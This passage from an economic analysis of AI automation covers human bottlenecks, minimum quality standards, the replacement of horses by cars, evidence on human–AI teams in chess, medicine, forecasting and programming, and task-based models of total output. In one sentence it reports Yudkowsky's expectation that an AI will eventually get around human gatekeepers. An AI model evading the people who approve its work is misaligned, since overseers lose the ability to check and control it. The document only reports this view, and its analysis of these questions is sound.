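times faster. With f = 0.1, this can never exceed 10. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an example in which generating a design takes a fifth of the total time. Making that stage 20 times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of only 1.235, and even an infinitely fast generator would only raise this to 1.25. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same law to teams of AI agents. Adding agents gets more of the routine work done, but they all still wait for a person to think through whatever is new.

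The gain from removing the person has no such ceiling. If the machines do her step as fast as they do the other steps, the gain is fs + 1 − f, which keeps growing as the machines get faster.

| Human share of the original time | Machines 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9-fold | 10.9-fold | 100.9-fold |
| 1% | 1.09-fold | 1.99-fold | 10.99-fold |
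| 0.1% | 1.01-fold | 1.10-fold | 2.00-fold |

Automating the human step in pieces would soften the jump only if the person's time shrinks faster than the machines speed up. If her hour shrinks to six minutes before she leaves, the final gain is twofold instead of 10.9-fold. But if the machines also become ten times faster over that period, the final gain stays at about elevenfold. Holden Karnofsky similarly warns on his blog *Cold Takes* that, for a whole economy, automating almost everything could be very different from automating everything.

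The last human step may be hard to remove. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that lets AI do several steps in a row and has a person check only the final result. For example, a data scientist might check a report without separately checking the analysis behind it. As AI takes over more steps, people make fewer checks, but each check takes the same effort however many steps come before it. In this model the last check never goes away, because AI can work unsupervised only on steps that feed into a later step done by AI.

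How far value jumps in the ten-hour example depends on whether we measure cost or turnaround. Suppose the person earns $50 an hour and running the machines for the whole job costs $4. The job costs $53.60 if she does the last hour and $4 if the machines do it all, a thirteenfold fall. If running the machines for the whole job costs $100, the total falls only from $140 to $100, because most of it was computing. Turnaround becomes 10.9 times faster in both cases.

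The gain in output from automating the last human step depends on how easily the firm can hire people to do it. One person doing the last hour of each job can finish 40 jobs a week, while a machine that does the whole job and never stops can finish 1,680. A firm that could already hire 42 people for the last step would gain no output from automating it, only lower costs and faster delivery. If the step requires a rare specialist, output could rise a great deal.

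### Dropping the person early

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano argued that by the time people leave a process completely, they will have been "modestly improving output rather than acting as a sharp bottleneck" (quoted in Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021, a published debate between the two). A firm that loses most of a machine's speed to one human step has a strong reason to automate that step, even if the machine does it worse.

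In the ten-hour job, suppose buyers accept lower quality in exchange for speed, so that ten jobs at a tenth of the quality are worth as much as one good job. When a person does the last step, the firm finishes one good job every 1.09 hours. When the machine does it, the firm finishes a job every 0.10 hours, but the quality depends on how well the machine does that step. The two arrangements are equally valuable when the machine's quality is about 9 per cent of the person's (0.10/1.09).

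The firm drops the human step at that point, and value doesn't jump, because the lower quality cancels out the extra speed. Value then rises with the machine's quality. The full 10.9-fold gain takes about three and a half years to arrive if quality doubles every year, or about nine years if it rises by ten percentage points a year. With a faster machine, the firm would switch sooner. At 1,000 times human speed, it would drop the person once the machine reached about 1 per cent of her quality.

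The result changes if the machine must reach a minimum quality before it may work alone. The table gives the value of output per hour, where 1 is the value when a person still does the last step.

| Machine's quality on the last step, compared with a person's | No minimum | Minimum of 50% | Minimum of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9.2% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 2.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 |
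| 75% | 8.2 | 8.2 | 1 |
| 100% | 10.9 | 10.9 | 10.9 |

If the machine must be at least as good as a person before it can take over the last step, a minimum of 100 per cent, the whole 10.9-fold gain arrives at once. With a minimum of 50 per cent, value jumps about fivefold and the rest of the gain follows gradually. A minimum below 9.2 per cent makes no difference, because the firm would have kept the person anyway. A minimum above 100 per cent makes the jump larger. Requiring the machine to be twice as good as a person would double it to nearly 22-fold.

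Laws and safety rules can set a minimum standard, and so can the product itself. Ten poor designs for a bridge are worth nothing if none of them would stand up, whereas ten poor drafts of an advertisement may be worth as much as one good draft, since the client can throw nine away. Christiano's answer is much stronger for work where people can easily discard failures, such as software, where automatic tests can sometimes pick out the one program that works.

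### Sudden reorganisation without a jump

In several recent models, firms reorganise abruptly as AI improves, which can look like evidence against Christiano. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models production in which the qualities of all the tasks multiply together, so one bad task spoils the product. When machines take over some of a worker's tasks, the worker can spend more time on the rest. Automating one task therefore changes how much the firm gains from automating the next, and it may be profitable to automate several together. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms automate in discrete steps even when machine quality improves smoothly. Demirer and colleagues also find that work can shift abruptly from people to AI when quality crosses a threshold.

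An abrupt change in who does the work doesn't have to cause an abrupt change in value. Suppose an AI system does two steps in a row and succeeds at each with probability p. A person takes half an hour to check a result, and the AI repeats any work that fails. If she checks each step separately, she spends an average of 1/p hours per finished job. If she checks only the final result, she spends 0.5/p² hours. The single check takes less of her time once p rises above 0.5, so the firm changes its whole procedure at that point. Because both procedures take her two hours when p = 0.5, her time per job doesn't jump at the switch, but it falls faster afterward as p continues to rise.

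The same reasoning applies whenever a firm can choose the cheapest arrangement and switch when two arrangements cost the same. Similarly, Gans (2026) finds in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that small shifts in the boundaries between jobs save firms very little, but that changes in the number of jobs, or the arrival of standardised ways to hand over work, cause discrete reorganisation.

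But firms can't always switch for free. Gwern argues in *‘tech economics’ directory* that companies have built their processes so thoroughly around human workers that they must redesign those processes to gain much from automation. Improvements in technology then build up unused until a crisis or a new competitor brings them into use. In the ten-hour example, a firm that waits until switching would double its output will switch when the machine reaches 18 per cent of human quality, and its output will jump at that point. The cost of switching acts like a minimum quality standard, though one much lower than full human quality.

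### How horses left transport

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to transform the world suddenly and disastrously, rejected Christiano's answer in their 2021 exchange. He called it "not a very good description of how horses got removed from automobiles" and gave the game of Go as a second counterexample. He didn't explain further, and said the question mattered little to his view. But the engine did replace the horse completely in each vehicle, instead of gradually taking over the pulling, and harnessing a horse to a working car would only have slowed it down.

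The history of transport as a whole looks different. Horses at first complemented nineteenth-century machines. Trade grew, and nearly all goods travelled partly by horse, even when a train carried them most of the way. Eric Morris (2007) reports in *From Horse Power to Horsepower* that the number of teamsters, who drove the wagons, rose by 328 per cent in ten large American cities between 1870 and 1900, while the population rose by 105 per cent. Much like the person in the ten-hour job, the horse did the slow last step of a process that machines had made fast.

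According to the historian James Flink, people commonly believed by 1903 that cars would soon replace horses. In 1900 Albert Pope, a leading car manufacturer, predicted that within ten years the large American cities would have more cars than they had horses at the time.

Cars spread rapidly but fairly steadily. Farm Collector, a magazine about old farm machinery, puts the number of motor vehicles in the United States at 8,000 in 1900 and more than 9 million in 1920, so the number doubled about every two years. Scientific American's *The Motor Vehicle, 1917* gives 140,300 cars and 2,900 trucks for 1907, so growth was somewhat faster before that year than after it. The American population of horses and mules didn't peak until 1920, at about 25 million.

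Chicago took decades to replace horses with cars. Chicago Public Library's *Horses Go Out of Business* reports 377 registered cars in 1900. By 1916 the city had 65,651 cars but still had 46,662 horse-drawn vehicles. Fewer than 2,000 horse-drawn vehicles were left in 1940, and 329 in 1950, many of them owned by rag and scrap metal collectors. The fastest changes came in the 1920s, a generation after the first cars.

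These are counts of vehicles and animals, so they don't measure value directly, but they fit the column of the table with no minimum. A car didn't have to match a horse at everything before anyone could buy one. Early cars were of little use on bad roads, and in 1900 the United States had only about 200 miles of paved road outside its cities, according to American Heritage. Buyers with good roads nearby could switch early, while others kept their horses. Each buyer probably switched when a car was only slightly better value for them, so few would have gained much on the day they bought it.

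Yudkowsky is therefore right about individual vehicles, in which the horse never became a minor helper. Horses still disappeared from transport gradually, because buyers had different needs and could choose for themselves. This supports Christiano's conclusion, though not for the reason he gave.

The comparison with cars probably makes the change from AI look smoother than it will be. Manufacturers had to build every car, and American output took a decade to grow from 4,000 in 1900 to 187,000 a year. An AI company can offer a new model to all its customers on the same day. If many of them are waiting for AI to be able to do the same last human step, they can all automate it at once, as long as there is enough computing power.

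### Minimum standards in practice

With self-driving cars, nearly the whole gain arrives at once, when the safety driver is removed. Until then, the company must pay her for the entire trip, even if the car does nearly all the driving. Without her, the car is no longer limited by a driver's shift and can run day and night, apart from charging and maintenance. The gain in speed is much smaller, because a driverless car still has to keep to the speed limit and wait in traffic.

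This jump happens one car and one place at a time. California, for example, issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial service. By mid-2026, Waymo was running cars without drivers in only some American cities, and most private cars worldwide still needed a driver. Because approval is local and fleets take time to build, the many small jumps add up to a gradual change in value across transport as a whole.

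The safety standard for driverless cars may also be higher than the one for human drivers, though Waymo's record with pedestrians and cyclists doesn't prove that anyone required its cars to be so much safer. If the public won't accept a machine that is only as safe as a person, the machine has more time to improve before it takes over, so the gain at that point is larger.

Medicine has minimum standards for individual tasks. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised an AI system that screens for diabetic eye disease without a clinician reading the image. Its developers had to show that it detected more than 85 per cent of patients with significant disease and correctly cleared more than 82.5 per cent of the others. A system just short of either figure would have failed the trial, however quickly and cheaply it worked. But the authorisation covered only one narrow test, and patients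 with a positive result still go to a specialist.

In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews some routine prescriptions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and after that the system can renew prescriptions in that class by itself. A doctor may need only a few minutes to approve a renewal, but the patient may wait days for that approval, so most of the gain comes from removing the wait. By treating each class separately, Utah has divided one large change into many small ones. Most medical decisions still need a clinician's approval, and removing each of those approvals could bring a separate gain.

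Some standards concern accountability rather than quality. In February 2026 the software developer Armin Ronacher described human review as the bottleneck that remains once AI writes code quickly. A machine can review code too, but if people believe that machines can't be held accountable, a person still has to understand the result. Some projects have responded by limiting how much code they accept. Pi, for instance, automatically closes contributions from anyone its maintainers don't already trust. Better AI can't meet a requirement for human accountability, so the gain that human review holds back keeps growing until people change the requirement or find a much quicker way to review.

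Yudkowsky expects such human gatekeepers to hold back most of the economic effect of AI. He argued in 2021 that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would achieve little, because design was no longer the main obstacle to using one. He expects this to continue until an AI can get around the gatekeepers, and then expects an abrupt change. Christiano accepted part of this. Yudkowsky and Christiano record that he thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to the AI's ability, and then one day became willing.

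## How long do human–machine teams outperform machines alone?

A firm may keep a person in a process because a law or a customer requires it. Otherwise, it has reason to keep that person only while they improve on what the machine would do alone, so tools that complement human labour can spread out a gain in value only during that period.

To show that the human adds something, a human–machine team has to do better than either member alone. A doctor with an AI system may do better than a doctor without one and still fail this test, because the AI system might do better still on its own.

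### When a person improves on the machine

Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions and gets 80 per cent right, a machine gets 90 per cent right, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 72 per cent of the questions, only the machine on 18 per cent, only the person on 8 per cent and neither on 2 per cent. If the person could always tell which answer was right when they disagreed, the team would get 98 per cent right. But if she uses her own answer instead of the machine's on a random fifth of the questions, the team gets 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 = 88 per cent right, which is worse than the machine's score on its own.

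Out of every 100 questions, the person and the machine disagree on 26, and the machine is right on 18 of those. The person therefore improves on the machine only if she settles more than 69 per cent of their disagreements correctly, which becomes harder as the machine gets better.

| Machine's accuracy | Share of disagreements the person must settle correctly to improve on it |
|---|---|
| 80% | 50% |
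| 90% | 69% |
| 95% | 83% |
| 99% | 96% |

If a person correctly settles 75 per cent of their disagreements with a machine, the two together outperform either alone while the machine's accuracy is between about 57 and 92 per cent. The machine passes through that range in about two and a half years if its error rate halves every year, or about twelve years if each halving takes five. A person who settles 90 per cent of disagreements correctly stays useful until the machine reaches about 97 per cent accuracy, which adds only a year and a half if the error rate halves every year.

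Independent errors are a generous assumption. A person who stumbles over the same hard questions as the machine has fewer chances to correct it.

### Chess and Go

Chess has the longest record of people and machines playing together. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1996 and lost to it in 1997. In June 1998 he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in the first match where both players could consult a computer, and they drew 3–3. Matches like this couldn't show whether a team was stronger than a computer alone, because both players had a computer's help.

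The freestyle tournaments came closer, because they allowed any mixture of people and programs. Ozymandias (2019), writing on a freestyle chess forum, dates the eight main events from May 2005 to April 2008 and says they made standalone supercomputers obsolete overnight. Two American amateurs won the first event, surprising people who had expected the grandmasters to win. But an entry running on a supercomputer called Hydra won the second. By then, people playing without computers had fallen behind the programs. The last time a strong grandmaster beat a top program in a serious game seems to have been in 2005, and the world champion Vladimir Kramnik lost the last major match between a person and a computer in 2006.

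*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* suggests that the teams' advantage was less dramatic. It uses a stronger program from 2013 to judge the moves in 850 performances by freestyle teams and about as many by computers in the same years. The teams had 85 of the 100 best scores for matching the stronger program's choice of move, but the average size of their errors was slightly larger than the computers'.

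By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others found it hard to see any major advantage in adding a person to a chess program. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, a program finished first and the best human–computer team came third. Kasparov still thought that year that a team with the right operator could beat the best machines. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) explains that the person had usually contributed more by choosing between programs that recommended different moves than by judging the position. The programs then became so strong that choosing between them no longer made sense. The choice matters again now that strong programs differ in how they work, but another program makes it.

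In chess, human–machine teams outperformed machines alone for about sixteen years if we count from Deep Blue's victory in 1997 to 2013, or about seven if we start from Kramnik's defeat in 2006, when programs on ordinary computers could beat anyone. Neither the start nor the end is clear-cut, and a few people would put the end later.

It is hard to find a jump in value at the end of this period. According to the ICGA, which ran the World Computer Chess Championship, the best programs rose from about 1,600 points on chess's Elo rating scale in 1974 to 3,600 today. That averages roughly 40 points a year, and a player with a 40-point lead can expect to score about 56 per cent. People bought chess programs for their home computers throughout the period, so much of the value came while players were using them as tools. The ICGA has ended its championship, saying that stronger programs would have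 no real research value.

People had much less time to be useful in Go than in chess. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the professional Fan Hui in October 2015, the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the top-ranked Ke Jie in May 2017. Go seems never to have had tournaments like chess's freestyle events, so there is no direct measurement of what a person could add to a program. But programs and professionals were close in strength for perhaps a year or two, compared with a decade or more in chess.

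After that, people may still have been able to improve a Go program's play, but only in rare positions. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, by exploiting a weakness that researchers had found with the help of another program. Someone watching for this mistake could have improved KataGo's play, even if she was far weaker at everything else.

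### A hundred experiments up to 2023

Outside games, the broadest evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments. The experiments come from 74 papers, out of 5,126 searched, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. These papers appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so the AI systems in them were much weaker than today's.

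Vaccaro and colleagues measured each effect in standard deviations, which allows comparison between experiments that scored people differently. On average, the teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a medium to large effect. But they did 0.23 worse than the person or machine alone, whichever was better (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The teams beat both members by 0.46 when people were better than the AI to begin with, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when it was better. This suggests that teams tend to stop outperforming the machine alone around the time it overtakes the person, much sooner than in chess. However, the review compared different tasks and did not follow any one task as the machine improved.

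Two of the tasks it covers illustrate the pattern well because the same researchers used the same design for both, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each. At classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the teams 90 per cent. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and the teams 69 per cent, which was worse than the AI alone. If people and the AI made errors independently and each question had two possible answers, people correctly settled about 86 per cent of their disagreements with the AI for the birds, but only about 60 per cent for the reviews. They needed to settle 69 per cent of the review disagreements correctly to match the AI's accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

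Teams also did better at creating something than at choosing from a list. In creative tasks they beat the better member by 0.19, though with only 34 effects this could be chance. In decisions they fell short by 0.27. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its advice made no significant difference.

The review leaves out problems that neither people nor machines can solve alone, like those in Ide and Talamàs's model, because there is no individual score to compare with the team's.

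### Doctors and language models

When researchers began testing doctors working with language models, AI that reads and writes text, the models alone often already outperformed the doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors diagnosed complex written cases. Doctors with access to OpenAI's GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Doctors using GPT-4 may have scored lower than it did alone because they asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

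Goh and colleagues then asked 92 doctors how they would manage patients' care. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes to each case. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that the doctors with GPT-4 still did not reliably outperform GPT-4 alone.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same cases and scoring as the first trial but changed how the doctors worked with the model. Some doctors saw the model's analysis before answering. Others wrote down their own answers first, and the model then compared these with its own and criticised both. Doctors who saw the analysis first averaged 85 per cent and those who answered first averaged 82 per cent, against 75 per cent for doctors without AI. Both groups using AI scored below the model alone,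 which scored 87 per cent in the detailed results, though the abstract gives 90. The model's score comes from only 30 answers, and it did not differ significantly from the scores of either group.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a study of skin conditions, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 doctors CORA, an AI system that cites medical sources for its answers. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The counts in the paper imply that CORA alone was right about 87.5 per cent of the time on these questions, and that either the doctor or CORA was right 94 per cent of the time. Doctors who always chose the better of the two answers would therefore have beaten CORA by about 6.5 percentage points.

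The doctors were not good enough at choosing between their own answers and CORA's. They switched to CORA's answer 64 per cent of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own 65 per cent of the time when they were right and it was wrong. At these rates, the team in the worked example would be right 88.7 per cent of the time, just below the machine's 90 per cent.

Citations made doctors more likely to accept both good and bad advice. When doctors thought a source supported CORA's answer, they accepted correct advice in 77 per cent of the cases where they had been wrong, compared with 34 per cent otherwise. But they resisted wrong advice only 35 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent otherwise.

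A human–machine team can fail to outperform the machine alone and still soften a jump in economic value. The size of the jump depends on how much of the machine's lead over people they have already gained by using the tool, a quantity similar to the transfer fraction.

| Task | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone | Share of the AI's lead that reached the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% | 78% |
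| Diagnosis, Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Diagnosis, Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Diagnosis, Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Skin conditions, Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% | 71% |

The two diagnosis trials are the most informative in the table because they used the same cases and versions of the same model. In the first, giving doctors the model produced almost none of the improvement that replacing them with it would have. In the second, it produced more than half. Different doctors took part and the samples were small, but it seems that how people work with a machine can matter as much as the machine itself.

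The problem persists with more recent models. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked 101 American doctors to write plans for cases that a general doctor would normally send to a specialist. Doctors with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did better than doctors without AI, but worse than leading models alone. Those who used it exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case on average, and often left out its good recommendations. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, those plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the model's. The doctors still knew things that the model missed, so a better way of working with it might restore the team's advantage.

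None of these trials shows an individual doctor with a language model clearly beating the model alone. For written cases, the period when such teams outperform models may have ended before anyone measured it, or may not have properly begun. Value can rise in the meantime because hospitals still want a doctor to make the decision. Wu and colleagues report that 66 per cent of American doctors already use language models. The trials scored written answers rather than patients' health, but if their gains carry over to real patients, some of the value is arriving through doctors now, and the rest would arrive when the model is allowed to act alone.

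### Combining answers by rule

People often choose badly between their own answer and a machine's. Collecting separate answers and combining them can avoid this problem. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both doctors and AI systems were more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone, because the two make different kinds of errors, which partly cancel out.

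Suppose a machine is right 90 per cent of the time and three people, answering separately, are each right 80 per cent of the time. The machine's answer stands unless all three people disagree with it. If all errors are independent, the group is right 94.4 per cent of the time. The group outperforms the machine alone until the machine's accuracy reaches about 98.5 per cent. If there is only one person and nothing indicates how confident she is, no such rule helps once the machine is more accurate than she is.

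How long human–machine teams outperform machines alone depends partly on how many people an organisation is willing to pay. Three doctors cost three times as much as one, and if they trained in similar places, they probably make some of the same errors.

### Forecasters

Machines have only recently caught up with the best people at predicting events. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs regular contests in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI programs answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935).

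The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals led by 20.03 points, so they typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 22 per cent higher than the bots did. By spring 2026 their lead was 1.25 points, or a little over 1 per cent. Some individuals remain ahead, and in the summer contest four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

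These contests compare people with machines but include no teams of professionals working with bots, so they can't show whether such a team would beat professionals or bots alone.

Other evidence also puts AI systems and the best human forecasters close together, but people disagree about how close. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of prediction. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concludes that the gap has probably closed. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagrees. Its *Not So Fast* criticises the benchmark's design and says that language models have not equalled superforecasters in the firm's own work for clients, though that comparison rests on a small sample.

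If people and machines are now about equally good at it, forecasting should be in the middle of the period when teams outperform machines alone. In the worked example, a person improves on an equally good machine as soon as she settles more than half of their disagreements correctly. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that a weaker forecaster with different errors can add more than a stronger one who repeats what the others say. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), for example, an AI system's forecasts were worse than betting-market prices, but combining the two beat the prices alone.

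One small pilot did test people working with AI. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, recruited students and other adults to forecast 30 questions from a betting market. The pilot scored errors from 0 to 100, where lower is better and always answering "50 per cent" earns 25. People alone scored 14.7 and the AI models alone averaged 5.5. The 42 people who had AI help averaged about 13.6, much closer to the score of people alone than to that of the models.

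Scores varied widely around that average. Of the 42 people, 24 mostly copied the model and scored 10.4, while nine used it to check a guess they had already made and scored 31.7, much worse than people with no AI. Another nine argued back and forth with the model and scored 3.8, better than the best model's 4.6. This last group tended to be more curious and better at seeing other points of view, and reasoning ability did not predict who did well with AI. Ming sorted people into these groups after watching how they worked, and the groups are small, so the pilot can't show that arguing with the model caused the better scores.

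Better forecasts do not always create more value. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a bakery where AI help made next-day sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales fell. A shop that bakes exactly what it expects to sell may waste less bread but run out more often. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to when machine forecasting will create value, and the contests do not measure what anyone gained from the forecasts.

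### Programmers

Trials in programming have usually tested whether AI tools make people faster, which is an easier test than whether people using AI outperform AI alone. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. The trial did not test AI working alone, so it cannot show whether the developers with AI outperformed it. The tools are also nearly two years old, a long time in this field.

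Programming resembles the creative tasks in which Vaccaro and colleagues found the best results for teams, and automatic tests make it easier to tell when the machine is wrong. Both are reasons to expect teams to stay useful for longer than in diagnosis. But trials that don't test the machine alone can't show when that period will end. For now, people still direct or check much of what coding systems produce, so value has already been rising while people and machines work together.

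### Why games may mislead

Chess has one task, choosing moves, and one result. A program has access to the whole board and can choose every move without anyone's approval. Once a person's advice no longer improves the program's play, there is nothing else in the game for that person to do.

A doctor also has to find out what is wrong by talking to patients and examining them, then persuade them to take the treatment. In the written trials, somebody had already collected the relevant facts, so the model didn't have to do that part of a doctor's work. A doctor may add nothing to the diagnosis and still be essential to the job. For example, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an August 2026 report that AI has considerably changed the work of radiologists, who interpret medical images, but has not replaced them, despite an earlier prediction that it would.

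A human–machine team can therefore outperform the machine alone for much longer on a whole job than on any one of its tasks. Suppose a job has ten tasks, the machine becomes helpful on one more task each year, and a person remains useful on each task for two and a half years after that. The team then has an advantage for eleven and a half years. To get the full benefit, the person must leave each task to the machine once she no longer adds anything to it. Most of the experiments did not let people do this. In more than 95 per cent of the human–AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, the person made the final decision, and only three experiments divided the work between person and machine in advance.

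In one respect, chess overstates how long human–machine teams remain useful. Freestyle players had an hour or more for each game and gave their time for the sport or a prize, whereas an employer has to pay for it. In the worked example, a person who settles 75 per cent of disagreements correctly raises accuracy from the machine's 90 per cent to 91.5 per cent, preventing 15 errors in every 1,000 questions. If she spends two minutes on each question and earns $50 an hour, each error she prevents costs about $111. That would be worth paying to prevent an error in a cancer diagnosis, but not in sorting holiday photographs.

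## If machine ability does jump, how much of the jump reaches total output?

When human help no longer improves a machine's work on a task, employers have reason to hand the task over completely. If this happens to many tasks at once, and no one has already been using the machines as tools, the level of ability applied to those tasks jumps. Total output may still rise only a little, because it also depends on the tasks that machines haven't taken over.

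Past gains in computing power have raised productivity far less than proportionally. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones notes that someone with a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody has become 100 million times more productive. Somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can do the inversion almost instantly.

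### Tasks that need one another

Economists study this with a task model, in which people or machines do many tasks and the results combine into total output. Aghion, Jones and Jones built such a model of AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They drew on William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while industries that are hard to improve take up more of it.

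Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model people and machines as perfect substitutes within any one task, so a firm uses whichever is cheaper. But different tasks are poor substitutes for one another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If a task becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to the rest, firms use 1 per cent more of it when σ is 1, but only 0.3 per cent more when σ is 0.3.

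When σ is below one, every task is necessary, and the scarcest is a weak link that limits output even with unlimited amounts of the others. The harmonic mean that Imas and colleagues use for coding and writing is the case where σ is 0.5. A firm with infinite coding skill and a writing score of 1 would have a competence of only 2.

This complementarity between tasks differs from that between a tool and its user, such as a navigation device and a driver. In the task model, a better computer improves only the tasks that computers already do, so it doesn't help a nurse dress a wound. It can still raise her wage, because a hospital that diagnoses patients faster has more of them waiting for her. Tools that complement their users make part of a gain arrive earlier, but weak links reduce the gain whether or not anyone used such tools first.

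### An infinite jump in some tasks

Jones and Tonetti consider an extreme case, in which machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. Let X be the combined output of those tasks and N the combined output of the rest. Total output Y then follows

Y^(−q) = aX^(−q) + bN^(−q), where q = (1 − σ)/σ,

and a and b are the weights of the two groups. In a competitive economy, each group's share of total costs equals its share of the right-hand side. If the tasks that machines will take over have a cost share of s, the other tasks account for the remaining 1 − s, so

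bN^(−q) = (1 − s)Y^(−q).

As X grows without limit, X^(−q) shrinks to zero and only the term for the other tasks is left. The new level of output, raised to the power −q, is therefore (1 − s)Y^(−q), which gives

new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software makes up about 2 per cent of American output. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, so the exponent is about 0.43 and infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1 per cent. For cognitive work, they start from the two-thirds of output that goes to workers and assume that machines take on half of this share. Infinite productivity in that third of the economy would raise output by about 19 per cent (the paper gives 18).

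| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Cost share s | Output multiplies by, if σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work | one third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nearly everything | 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| All but the last hundredth | 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

At σ = 0.5, infinite productivity in a small industry raises total output by about that industry's cost share. Jones used this rule when he told Stanford alumni in May 2026 that infinite software would make people "just 2% richer". At σ = 1, infinite productivity in a single task makes output infinite.

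American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, so a sudden gain of 19 per cent would equal nearly nine years of earlier progress. That is just short of the ten years that AI Impacts uses as its threshold for a discontinuity, even though machine ability at a third of the economy's work has become infinite. If σ is 0.5 instead, the jump equals about 20 years of progress, and if it is 0.75, about 61 years.

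In this calculation, a modest improvement in the productivity of cognitive work would raise output almost as much as an infinite one. If σ were 0.3, doubling productivity would raise output by 14 per cent, a fourfold improvement by 18 per cent, and a tenfold one by almost the full 19 per cent that infinite productivity would bring. Further improvements would add little because everything else needed for production would be scarce.

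Weak links also make imperfect tools better at softening a jump. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example with a transfer fraction of 0.6, that tools first made all cognitive work 2.4 times as productive and replacing the people then raised productivity to four times its original level. The tools would raise output by 16 per cent, and replacement would add only about 2 per cent more.

### When people and capital move

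These figures assume that everyone stays where they are. But if machines did all cognitive work at no cost, a third of the economy's inputs would have nothing left to do. Suppose that all the freed workers and capital move to the remaining tasks, and are as productive there as those already doing them. The remaining tasks then have 1/(1 − s) times as many inputs as before, and their output rises by the same factor. The total gain becomes

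(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)) × 1/(1 − s) = (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ)).

With σ at 0.3, the gain from cognitive work rises from 19 to 78 per cent. This calculation is this report's, not Jones and Tonetti's, although the same exponent appears in their paper for the case where a fixed workforce concentrates on fewer tasks. The table extends the calculation to finite improvements, also with σ at 0.3.

| Productivity in cognitive work multiplies by | Output gain before anyone moves | Output gain after people and capital have moved |
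|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 22% |
| 4 | 18% | 39% |
| 10 | 19% | 56% |
| 100 | 19% | 74% |
| Infinity | 19% | 78% |

Before workers move to other tasks, a hundredfold improvement in machine ability adds hardly more to total output than a fourfold one. After they move, it adds nearly twice as much as the fourfold improvement, because better machines free more people to do other work.

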